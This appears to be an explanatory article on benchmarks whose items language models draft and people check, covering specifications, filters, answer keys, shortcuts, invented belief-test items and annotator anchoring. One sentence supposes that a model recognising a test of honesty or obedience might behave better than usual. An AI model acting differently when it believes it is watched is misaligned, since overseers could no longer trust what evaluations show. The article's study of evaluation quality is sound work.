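# Benchmarks written by language models and checked by people

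## What these benchmarks are and what their scores are meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI systems to compare their scores. People used to write the questions. Many builders now have people check a first draft written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% included at least some material from a language model.

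One test question, with everything that belongs to it, is an item. The following item is invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Context | Ilse puts her passport in the desk drawer and goes to work. While she is out, her brother Tomas moves it to the kitchen shelf. He does not tell her. In the evening Ilse comes home and starts to pack. |
| Question | Where does Ilse believe her passport is? |
| Options | A. On the kitchen shelf. B. In the desk drawer. C. In Tomas's coat. D. In the car. |
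| Key | B |

The key is the answer that the builders record as correct, and the wrong options, here A, C and D, are distractors. The item follows the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. Ilse did not see the passport move, so she should still believe it is in the drawer. Option A is the most effective distractor, because a reader who follows the passport and forgets what Ilse knows would choose it. C and D name places that the story never mentions, so a test-taker can rule them out without understanding belief. Guessing between the other two raises its expected score on such items from 25% to 50%.

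The worked calculations from here on use another invented example, a belief benchmark of 1,000 items of this kind. Each item has four options and is about what a character in a short story believes. A language model called G drafted the items, and people checked them.

### From specification to score

Benchmark builders start with a specification, which states the skill to test, the topics to cover and the form of the items. A language model, called the generator, drafts items to fit the specification. Filters, which may be simple rules or other models, remove drafts that are malformed, repetitive or off topic. Annotators, the people who check or answer items, judge the remaining drafts. The builders then give the items that pass to the test-takers, the models whose ability or behaviour they want to measure, and publish the scores.

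The order varies, and people may see less of the material than a reader would expect. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a French multiple-choice test of regional knowledge about France. The specification called for 12 themes, 13 regions and five options per item, one of them always "I don't know". Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, drafted 4,354 items from documents the team had selected by hand. Two volunteers checked 1,092 of these with the answer key visible and judged 970 correct. The validation rate, which is the share of checked items that annotators accept, was therefore 88.8%.

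Another model, Claude Opus 5, screened the other three quarters, using the volunteers' verdicts and comments as a guide, which left 3,173 items. Thirty-two models then answered all of them. On 190 items, fewer than a tenth of the models chose the answer marked correct, so the team sent those items back to the volunteers. They removed 41, typically because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. The published benchmark has 3,132 items.

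Even if the two human reviews covered entirely different drafts, the volunteers saw fewer than 1,300 of them. The decision to keep most of the published items was therefore made by a model, guided by the volunteers' verdicts. All 41 rejected items had passed the earlier stages.

### Why builders turned to models

The first reasons for having language models write benchmarks were cost and speed. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, earn more per hour if they work fast, and Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, point out that this rewards them for reusing one pattern across many questions. This incentive doesn't apply to a model, which also returns a batch of questions at once, so the builder can read them, change the instructions and try again. *YourBench* (2025) presents software that turns any collection of documents into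 a test. The software produced new versions of seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, in under five minutes each and for less than $15 in total.

That sum did not cover any human checking. Gill and colleagues paid people $1,744 for 1,242 answers to their generated questions, or about $1.40 per answer. At that rate, three human answers to every item in the belief benchmark would cost about $4,200. Generating items with a model costs almost nothing, so checking is the main expense, and builders short of money will be tempted to spend less on it.

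Older tests can also become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level any model has reached. Its index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, and converts the ratio R into exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the test no longer separates the leading models. Of 60 well-known benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. Among the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% counted as saturated.

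The figure of nearly one half depends heavily on one setting, much more than the ranking of the benchmarks does. Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of items, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating. Suppose the top five models on the belief benchmark ran from 92% down to 90%. The index would be about 0.93, in the "very high" band. With all 1,000 items in the formula, it would be about 0.09, which counts as low. When they used full item counts in a sensitivity check, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

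Other builders wanted tests that did not yet exist. A team working on Icelandic could machine-translate an English benchmark, but *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that a question set drafted by a model and corrected by people was much better than the machine-translated ones, though it too contained errors. Tests of behaviour have even fewer ready-made sources, since school exams don't cover things like whether a chatbot flatters its users. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) followed the example of Ethan Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 had models write tests for new kinds of model behaviour. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that research has concentrated on how to generate data and has paid limited attention to how good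 the data are.

### From crowdworkers to generators

The main worry about model-written items goes back to a benchmark that people wrote. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed photo captions to about 2,500 crowdworkers. Each caption served as a premise, and a worker wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus has 570,152 pairs. A test-taker sees a premise and a hypothesis and must name the relation between them.

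A model should need the premise as well as the hypothesis to identify the relation between them, because whether "the man is sleeping" contradicts a caption depends on the caption. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone chose the right relation for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar collection from more varied kinds of text, the classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

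The crowdworkers' habits explain the result. They often made a sentence false by adding a negation such as "nobody", or by writing that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They made a sentence merely possible by adding a purpose or a cause. True sentences tended to be short and to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors." as an example of a true caption.

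Such a pattern is called an artefact. It comes from how people or models made the items, and it correlates with the key but isn't part of the skill under test. A shortcut is a way of answering that uses the artefact instead of the skill. In the belief benchmark, suppose G wrote only stories in which the character misses the change, and always named the original place first. A program that picked the first place in the story would then score 100%.

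Gururangan and colleagues also tested how much serious models relied on the artefacts. The best of the three scored 86.5% on the full Stanford test, 93.4% on the pairs that the premise-blind classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. Since 72.7% is far above the one in three expected from guessing, the model had probably learned something about inference, but less than its overall score implied. The harder pairs are also an imperfect measure. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing the false hypotheses that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue.

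Human checking had not exposed any of this. Bowman and colleagues had sent about a tenth of their pairs to four further annotators each, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. The annotators were careful, but they read one pair at a time, so they could not see an artefact, which is a pattern across many pairs and does not make any single pair wrong.

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used a language model to write the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question gave the opening of a video caption, and the caption's real ending was the correct answer. The model wrote 1,023 other endings for each opening. Classifiers that looked only at style removed the endings that were easy to tell from the real one, and crowdworkers checked the rest. People got 88% right on the finished set of 113,000 questions, while the models of the day stayed below 60%.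 BERT soon passed 86%, and *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the process with stronger generators and classifiers.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had software assemble whole sentence pairs and asked people only to label them. Neither of the two versions they tried beat having crowdworkers write the examples. But they judged the pairs mainly as training data, so the result is only weak evidence of how well such pairs would work as a test.

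Within three years, language models could write usable stories. Gandhi and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,000 items about beliefs, a real counterpart to the invented one here. GPT-4 filled each slot in a template with one sentence (what the character wants, what she sees, what then changes, whether she notices), and the team combined the sentences into 25 versions of each of 200 stories. In one story, a colleague swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk. The barista sees the swap in only some versions, so a model that always chooses the original state gets one version in each such pair wrong. A model got credit for the mistaken-belief version only if it also answered the other version correctly.

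In more recent pipelines such as CARTE, a language model drafts the question, the options and the answer key together. Older methods remain in use, and most of the well-known multiple-choice sets that *BenchMarker* (2026) lists came from student exams or crowdworkers. Using language models as writers did not remove an old problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers also do well without seeing the premise on inference pairs that language models wrote.

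### What a score of 90% assumes

Suppose a model answers 900 of the 1,000 belief items correctly. How far we can trust that score depends partly on its reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If the items are a random sample of all the items G might have written, the standard error of the score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and a new set of 1,000 items would usually give a score between 88% and 92%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

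A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. The program that picks the first place named in the story would score 100% every time. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability the builders say it measures. Bean and colleagues describe a chain from a phenomenon (here, reasoning about beliefs) to a task (questions about short stories), then to a metric (the share of correct answers) and finally to a claim about the phenomenon. In their sample, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that the chain held.

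For a model-written benchmark, the step from "the model scored 90%" to "the model can reason about what people believe" needs four assumptions.

1. The keys are right. If 50 of the 1,000 keys were wrong, a test-taker that reasoned perfectly would score 95%, and one that shared the generator's mistakes could overtake it.
2. The items need the skill. A shortcut breaks this assumption even when every key is correct. So, in a milder way, do items that are sound but too easy, a fault that Gill and colleagues found in generated reading tests.
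3. No test-taker is favoured. G may do better than its rivals on items that G wrote, an advantage known as self-bias, and a model closely related to G might share it.
4. The test-taker responds as it would elsewhere. A model that treats a story as an exam question may track beliefs with care there and lose track of them in a long conversation with a user. The gap could be wider in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual.

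Annotators can catch a wrong answer key and judge whether an item looks like a question about belief. But by reading items one by one, they will not see a pattern that runs through several hundred stories, or an advantage that appears only when G's score is compared with another model's. They also cannot see how a model acts outside the test. A high validation rate is therefore evidence mainly that the answer keys are right.

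## Specifying and generating the items

### Defining the skill and setting quotas

A specification must define the skill closely enough that a generator can follow it and an annotator can check the result. "Reasoning about beliefs" is too loose. The generator could satisfy it with stories in which every character sees an object being moved, and a test-taker could answer those by remembering where the object is. A tighter specification would require a character who misses the move, a story that shows how she missed it, and a question about what she believes afterwards. It must also require about as many stories in which the character sees the move, so that the object's old location is not always the right answer.

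That last requirement is a quota, a set number of items of one kind. Builders also set quotas for topic, format and difficulty, because a generator without quotas tends to return a narrow range of items. For example, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that problems asking for a computation made up about 49% of the maths problems written by people and 81% of those written by models. Problems that asked students to analyse something or connect ideas each made up less than 1% of the models' output.

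In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write whole tests and then measured how good the tests were. They started from four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend). From each they extracted a domain card, a structured file that lists topics, typical terms, sample questions and any requirements about language or images. A model then wrote items from the card to fill quotas for topic, format and five levels of difficulty, from simple recall to long chains of reasoning. After each batch, software counted which quotas were still short and prompted the model for more items of those kinds. A topic missing from the original benchmark will probably be missing from the new test too, because the card is based on that benchmark.

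Using a variety of formats can also mean discarding more items. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, their checks removed 6% of the multiple-choice items with one right option, 15% of the open-ended items, 20% of the items with several right options, and 24% of those that required a structured answer such as a table.

### Prompting the generator

The prompt turns the specification into instructions for one batch. Zheng and colleagues required every item to have the same labelled fields, including the question, the options, the key, a short explanation and the intended difficulty. Software can then reject incomplete items before anyone reads them. *YourBench* has the generator quote the passages that support each answer, and drops the item unless the quotations' match to the source document scores above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This catches invented quotations, but an exact quotation may still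 not support the answer.

Generators also repeat themselves, since a model that starts each batch in a new conversation has no record of what it wrote before. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions at a time, 200 times over. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was around 5% for ideas about sustainable packaging. To reduce repetition, they showed the model its recent ideas, pointed it to neglected categories, and rejected any new idea too similar to an old one.

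Builders usually find near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. *CreativeBench* (2026) flags pairs of programming problems with a similarity above 0.85, while *YourBench* groups questions above 0.9 and keeps one from each group. *AgentAtlas* (2026) instead compares runs of five words and removes an item if its overlap with an earlier one exceeds 0.7. Comparing words would miss two belief stories with the same plot but different names. To expose a shortcut, the belief benchmark deliberately includes pairs of stories that differ only in whether Ilse sees the passport move. Its builders would have to exempt these pairs, because they would look like duplicates when their embeddings were compared.

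The choice of generator also affects how valid and varied the questions are. Annotators for *YourBench* judged 96% of the questions from OpenAI's o3-mini valid, but those questions covered a narrow range. Qwen2.5 32B, a smaller open model, wrote more varied questions with somewhat lower validity. For this reason, the software can pool questions from several models.

### Drafting more than needed

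Because many drafts fail, builders generate more items than they need and filter them, a method known as overgenerate-and-filter. For example, *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) started from 30,000 pieces of evidence. Only 3,407 of the resulting samples (11.36%) passed its automatic checks, and 2,000 were published after human validation. At that pass rate, the belief benchmark would need about 8,800 drafts to leave 1,000 for people to check.

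Some filters remove easy items. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discarded every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly. *ActuBench* (2026) kept the 100 of its 200 actuarial questions that models missed most often. Such filters leave room for stronger models to score higher, but they also raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose G drafts 2,000 belief items and 100 have a wrong key. If a screening model is marked wrong on 20% of the sound items and 95% of the faulty ones, and the builders keep only those items, they are left with 380 sound items and 95 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 20%.

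The items that models fail need the most careful human review. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of understanding architecture, tested four models on 2,200 candidate items and sent the 1,013 that no more than two models answered correctly to manual review. All four models failed 147 of these, which may be difficult, ambiguous or wrong.

Quality filters can remove sound items because they are hard. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) tested this by having a model judge problems from MATH, an established set that the study treated as entirely correct. The judge wrote longer analyses of harder problems, made more mistakes in them, and so rated those problems lower for correctness. *STaD* (2026) filtered three existing benchmarks, found that a small model's accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points, and concluded that the filter had mostly removed ambiguous or noisy items. But removing good, difficult items would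 also have raised accuracy. It is safer to have people read a sample of the rejected items as well as the accepted ones.

### Where the key comes from

Letting the generator write the key, as in CARTE, costs little and works for any subject. But if the generator gets a topic wrong, it will write a wrong key that sounds confident, and it may approve that key when asked to check it. In *AgentAtlas*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items and the keys, and was then one of the two models that decided which items to keep. Even keys written as runnable code need checking. For *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a model wrote programming problems with test functions that mark a solution right or wrong, and six professional annotators judged 87.6% of the items they checked to be valid.

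A builder can also fix the answer key before generation. For *RankJudge* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues built pairs of conversations to test models that grade other models. They prompted the generator to put one particular flaw, such as a self-contradiction, into one turn of one conversation. The key is correct only if the generator followed the instruction and made no other mistake. A second model checked for this, but a human audit found wrong labels among the hardest pairs, and the team removed those.

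People can supply the answer key instead. *HeurekaBench* starts from scientific findings that researchers had already validated and uses a model only to turn them into questions. Errors can then come from how the model words the questions. Some findings had several parts, and the researchers had tested only one of them, so the benchmark's builders had to remove questions about the untested parts by hand. This approach also works only where someone has already done the research, or where the builder can pay experts to answer.

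### Computing the key with a program

For some skills a program can work out the answer. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, present ExploreToM, which builds a story as a list of actions and updates a record after each one. The record covers where everything is, what each character believes, and what each character thinks the others believe. An action normally changes the beliefs of the characters who witness it and leaves everyone else's as they were. Applied to the passport story, with Tomas watching at the start, the record looks like this:

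| Action | Passport is in | Ilse believes | Tomas believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse puts the passport in the desk drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Ilse leaves for work | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Tomas moves it to the kitchen shelf | Shelf | Drawer | Shelf |
| Ilse comes back to the bedroom | Shelf | Drawer | Shelf |

The last row contains the key to "Where does Ilse believe her passport is?" The program can also answer "Where does Tomas think Ilse believes it is?" The answer is again the drawer, because Tomas knows that Ilse was out. The program works out the keys without a language model. A model suggests names, rooms and objects beforehand, and can rewrite each action as more natural prose afterwards.

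The guarantee covers only the list of actions, so a key can become wrong when a model rewrites the list as prose. If the model writes that Ilse makes tea in the kitchen before she packs, she has probably seen the passport on the open shelf, and the key is wrong. ExploreToM's prompts specify opaque containers, which reduces this risk, and a second model call checks each rewritten passage. Even so, Sclar and colleagues found that a person's answers matched the keys on 99 of 100 questions about the plain stories and 89 of 100 about the rewritten ones. Each set came from only 12 stories, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers used the plain versions for the benchmark. Rewriting also made the questions easier, partly because the prose sometimes stated what a character knew.

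ExploreToM also searches for difficult stories. It extends partial stories a few actions at a time, asks a target model questions about them, and continues from those where the model's accuracy is low and that still seem likely to meet the builder's requirements, such as the number of characters. With the same amount of computation, accuracy was only 2 percentage points lower on the resulting stories than on a set made by generating extra stories and keeping the hardest, though the search produced shorter stories. The simpler method is probably good enough for most builders.

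In the hardest settings, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B 0%, but both are 2024 models and the stories were chosen to be difficult for them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapted ExploreToM into a planning task in which the model must move people and objects until the characters hold certain beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and did better than the human participants.

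Even when its answer keys are correct, ExploreToM is open to shortcuts. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that two rules answer 87% of its questions without tracking anyone's beliefs. One rule answers questions about rooms with the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other answers questions about containers with the last container mentioned. They also found that questions which only require tracking objects and events are more prone to such shortcuts than questions about intentions. This limits what programs can offer, because they can track objects and events most easily.

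Part of the problem is which questions the builders include. About half of ExploreToM's questions have the same answer whichever character they ask about. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, that was true of more than 90% of the questions, so a builder needs a quota for questions whose answer depends on the character. The number of questions can also be misleading. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) counts 13,309 questions in the ExploreToM set but only 619 different stories, or more than 21 questions for each. A model that misreads one story may get several of them wrong, so its score is more uncertain than it would be if the questions were independent.

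### What BenchBench found about generators

Zheng and colleagues used the same six generators for all nine combinations of subject, language and use of images, and added two more for the English computer science test. Ten models (twelve for that test) then answered the items. Software marked most answers, and another model graded the roughly 22% that were open-ended or structured. Automatic checks, including a model that looked for ambiguity and wrong answer keys, reduced the number of items from 16,669 to 14,893.

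The main measure of quality was discrimination, which is the correlation across the panel between answering an item correctly and doing well on the other items. A high value means that strong models tend to get the item right and weak ones tend to get it wrong. A negative value means the reverse, often because the answer key is wrong.

| Generator | Items rejected | Mean discrimination of kept items | Items with negative discrimination | Fatal flaws in human audit |
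|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 1 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 2 of 25 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 0 of 22 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 2 of 25 |

Generators with more rejected items tended to have lower discrimination among their remaining items, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues infer that many tests look hard because their items are ambiguous or wrong. The correlation is weak evidence for this because it covers only six generators and, based on the figures in the table, weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

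Wrong answer keys can make a test look harder and narrow the gap between strong and weak models. Suppose a strong model answers 95% of sound belief items correctly and a weak one 60%, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If 100 of the 1,000 keys mark a wrong option as correct, the strong model's score falls to about 86% and the weak model's to about 55%, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to about 30. The weak model scores higher than the strong one on the 100 faulty items, because it is more likely to choose the wrong option marked as correct.

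The human audit gives only weak evidence of how many items were faulty. Two people rated a sample of 150 items, and both completed their ratings for 146. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%), but the agreement figures imply that both found one in only a single item. The association between these flaws and the automatic rejection rates was positive, but the interval was wide enough to include a clearly negative one. Doubao had the second-highest rejection rate but no fatal flaws in the audit.

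About a quarter of the items were meant to be adversarial, meaning clear and fair but aimed at a mistake models are likely to make. The checks rejected 18.5% of these and 8.1% of the standard items. Rejections also rose with intended difficulty, from 4.3% at the lowest level to 19.9% at the highest. Asking for harder items seems to produce more flawed ones, although a model judge may have rejected some that were valid but hard.

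The adversarial items lowered the stronger models' accuracy by very different amounts depending on the generator and the subject. The largest drop was 62.1 points, on belief questions that Qwen3-Next wrote in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of effective design. But Qwen3-Next also had the highest rejection rate and the most items with negative discrimination, so people should check the answer keys for the Chinese belief questions before accepting that interpretation.

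The model that answers questions best may not be the best one to generate them. The rank correlation between a model's strength at answering and the quality of the tests it wrote was only about 0.37, and even that figure is uncertain because at most eight models took both roles. Besides finding the right option, a model writing a useful question must follow the quotas, rule out other defensible answers and anticipate where weaker models will go wrong. A strong model can easily write a correct question that every model on the panel answers correctly, which does not help distinguish between them.

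The best generator also changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall, yet its Chinese computer science items had higher discrimination than any other generator's, and the checks rejected only 5.0% of them. The checks rejected 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's items in English computer science and 23.9% in Chinese. A builder would do better to have several models draft small batches from the actual specification, and people check them, than to rely on an overall ranking.

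## Setting up the human check

After the filters have run, human annotators check the remaining drafts. The builders decide what the annotators see, in what order, and which questions they must answer about each item. Those decisions determine which faults the annotators can find.

### Four designs

In the weakest design, an annotator reads the item with its key showing and approves or rejects it, as CARTE's volunteers did. The annotators for *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of systems that grade model answers, watched a 60-minute training video and then checked pre-filled labels. This kind of check is quick and catches plainly wrong keys, such as one that names a place missing from the story. It tends to miss errors that annotators would notice only by working out the answer themselves. In the earlier example where Ilse makes tea beside the open shelf, the key "In the desk drawer" is wrong.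 An annotator who sees that key can still confirm that Ilse put the passport there and was out when Tomas moved it, and may approve the item without considering the tea.

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of specific questions. The one in *BenchMarker* has 19 rules from education research. They require, for example, that an item has one right answer, that its distractors are plausible, and that the question's grammar does not give the answer away. The rubric prompts annotators to check for faults they might not think of themselves, but they will also overlook whatever it leaves out. For example, crowdworkers rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items from MultiWikiQA, a question set that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia articles, at about 2.68 out of 3, but they were told to ignore whether the questions were answerable. When three Icelandic researchers examined a sample for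 *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, they accepted fewer than half. One question asked which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, a name that appears nowhere in the article.

Blind answering would probably have exposed that question, because anyone trying to answer it would have looked for Sigurjón and not found him. In this method, annotators answer each item without seeing the key, and software compares their answers with the key. A wrong key produces a mismatch unless the annotator makes the same mistake as the generator.

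A question with a correct answer key can still be a bad question. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents software that writes quizzes from the day's news. Each member of one panel checked 25 answer keys against the source articles, and the panel found no wrong keys. A separate panel judged whether 200 questions were clear and accepted 92% of them. The rejected questions included "When was George Foreman born?", which tests old knowledge in a quiz about fresh news.

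Blind answering can still miss an item with two right answers. Suppose option D in the passport item read "In her desk" instead of "In the car". Most annotators would choose "In the desk drawer", which matches the key, and a test-taker that chose D would lose a point for a correct answer. In the strongest design, annotators therefore also try to defend each of the other options after answering. This step matters most when a model has written the distractors. *BenchMarker* reports that MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with extra options from a language model, contains items with more than one correct answer.

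The table gives a rough judgement of how often each design would catch a fault.

| Fault | Approval with key shown | Rubric | Blind answering | Blind answering plus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key contradicts the story outright | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Key is wrong for a subtle reason | Rarely | If a rule covers it | Usually | Usually |
| Question is unclear | Sometimes | If a rule covers it | Usually, as scattered answers | Usually |
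| A second option is defensible | Rarely | If a rule covers it | Sometimes | Usually |
| Annotators misread the story as G did | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Artefact runs through many items | No | Rarely | No | No |

### What a visible answer does to annotators

The main reason to hide the key is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured anchoring in 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid and vaccines with any of 20 themes, and five people read each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The workers' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they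 saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on the format.

The change made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions instead of GPT-4's. A builder who shows annotators G's keys runs a similar risk, because the annotators may settle doubtful items in G's favour and G may later be scored on the same benchmark.

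Suggestions did not save time. Workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Suggestions also did not significantly change how often workers failed the comprehension checks (11.6% overall), so attention checks of this kind would not have revealed the anchoring. The main limitation is that themes are a matter of interpretation. The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's, but not that they got worse, and most benchmark items leave less room for interpretation.

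Expertise doesn't reliably protect against anchoring. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of interview transcripts. Each expert worked on one transcript without help and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their chance-corrected agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Agreement rose for all four experts, but it went from 29.0% to 84.4% for one and only from 59.6% to 62.2% for another. With four people and four transcripts, the average is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts were much faster with suggestions, reading 225 words a minute instead of 96, so benchmark builders have an incentive to show suggestions.

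The closest experiment to approving an item with its answer key shown is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 2,784 people tables from company reports, stated a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. They had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions on the screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that took specialist knowledge to confirm.

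Each of these percentages comes from a few tables, so the exact values may not carry over, but the pattern is worrying for the belief benchmark. A key that names the wrong room is like a swapped digit, while a story in which Ilse should have noticed the passport is more like a broken definition, because the annotator must apply a rule about who knows what to catch the error.

Participants later performed the same whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all right, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues also required some participants to correct any figure they rejected. Those participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy barely changed. A form should therefore require as much work to approve a suggestion as to reject it. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey,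 those with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the task.

A model's answer can still help if annotators see it after giving their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring facts about speakers from their words, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. In routine work, people were usually right when they applied a label, but for many labels they missed about half of the cases, and the model found some of these. Benchmark builders can do the same by locking the annotator's answer, revealing the key, and then asking whether the annotator wants to change anything.

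The same precaution applies to open-ended items, where an automated grader may influence the people who check it. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own grading criteria and graded a model's answer before they saw the automated criteria or score. But they could read the instructor's reference solution throughout, so this order did not protect them from anchoring on errors in that solution.

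### Who checks, and how many people per item

Crowdworkers are the cheapest annotators, but they may judge question quality differently from experts. *BenchMarker* cites a 25% disagreement between the two groups from Moore, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing the Evaluation of Multiple-Choice Questions Using Item-Writing Flaws and Bloom's Taxonomy*, so two of the *BenchMarker* researchers did the labelling themselves. One labelled every item, and the other, who had the same background, labelled a random 50 for each measure. They agreed more than 80% of the time. The tasks differed, but some of the disagreement in both cases probably comes from the difficulty of judging question quality.

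Researchers who wrote the prompts for a benchmark cannot answer its items blind, because they know what the key is supposed to be, and they have an interest in the items passing. Outside experts avoid both problems and are necessary for some subjects. For *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of whether models can interpret sensor data from industrial robots, an expert with analysis software answered 60 items. The expert scored 0.96 out of 1 on questions about the robot's state and 0.98 on questions about the effects of events, but only 0.625 on ten questions about what would have happened in other circumstances.

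The team thinks the items are sound and attributes the low score to a lack of tools for such predictions. The mismatches alone cannot show whether the team is right, because blind answers are informative only if the annotator can do the task. Any attentive reader fluent in the language can answer the questions in the belief benchmark, but deciding whether an item tests belief requires understanding the specification.

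With only one annotator per item, a benchmark's builders can't tell a careless answer from a faulty item. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. Three graduate students independently labelled each recorded attempt and wrote down their reasons. When they disagreed, experienced researchers reviewed the case. The labelling, the reviews and a second check of the hard cases took about 800 hours.

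The written reasons matter because a majority vote can give the wrong result. If two annotators choose the key and the third explains why another option is also correct, the third may be the only one who read the item carefully. Sending every disagreement to a reviewer takes time, even when the items are sound. Suppose each annotator answers 95% of sound belief items correctly and their mistakes are independent. All three will match the key on about 86% of the items, so the reviewer will receive about 140 of every 1,000 sound items. Builders who don't plan for this review time will be tempted to settle the disagreements by vote.

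### Checking every item or a sample

*BenchMarker* surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Many other builders check a sample, which lets them estimate how many items are faulty but leaves the faults in the unchecked items. If 50 of the 1,000 belief items are faulty, a random sample of 200 will contain about 10 of them, and the other 40 or so will remain in the benchmark.

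*Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) had people review every generated question and, separately, audit the automated labels that recorded which pages contained the evidence for each answer. The auditors initially agreed with 92% of the labels and then resolved the remaining discrepancies. Auditing only a sample of the labels could have revealed the same problem, but errors outside the sample would have remained.

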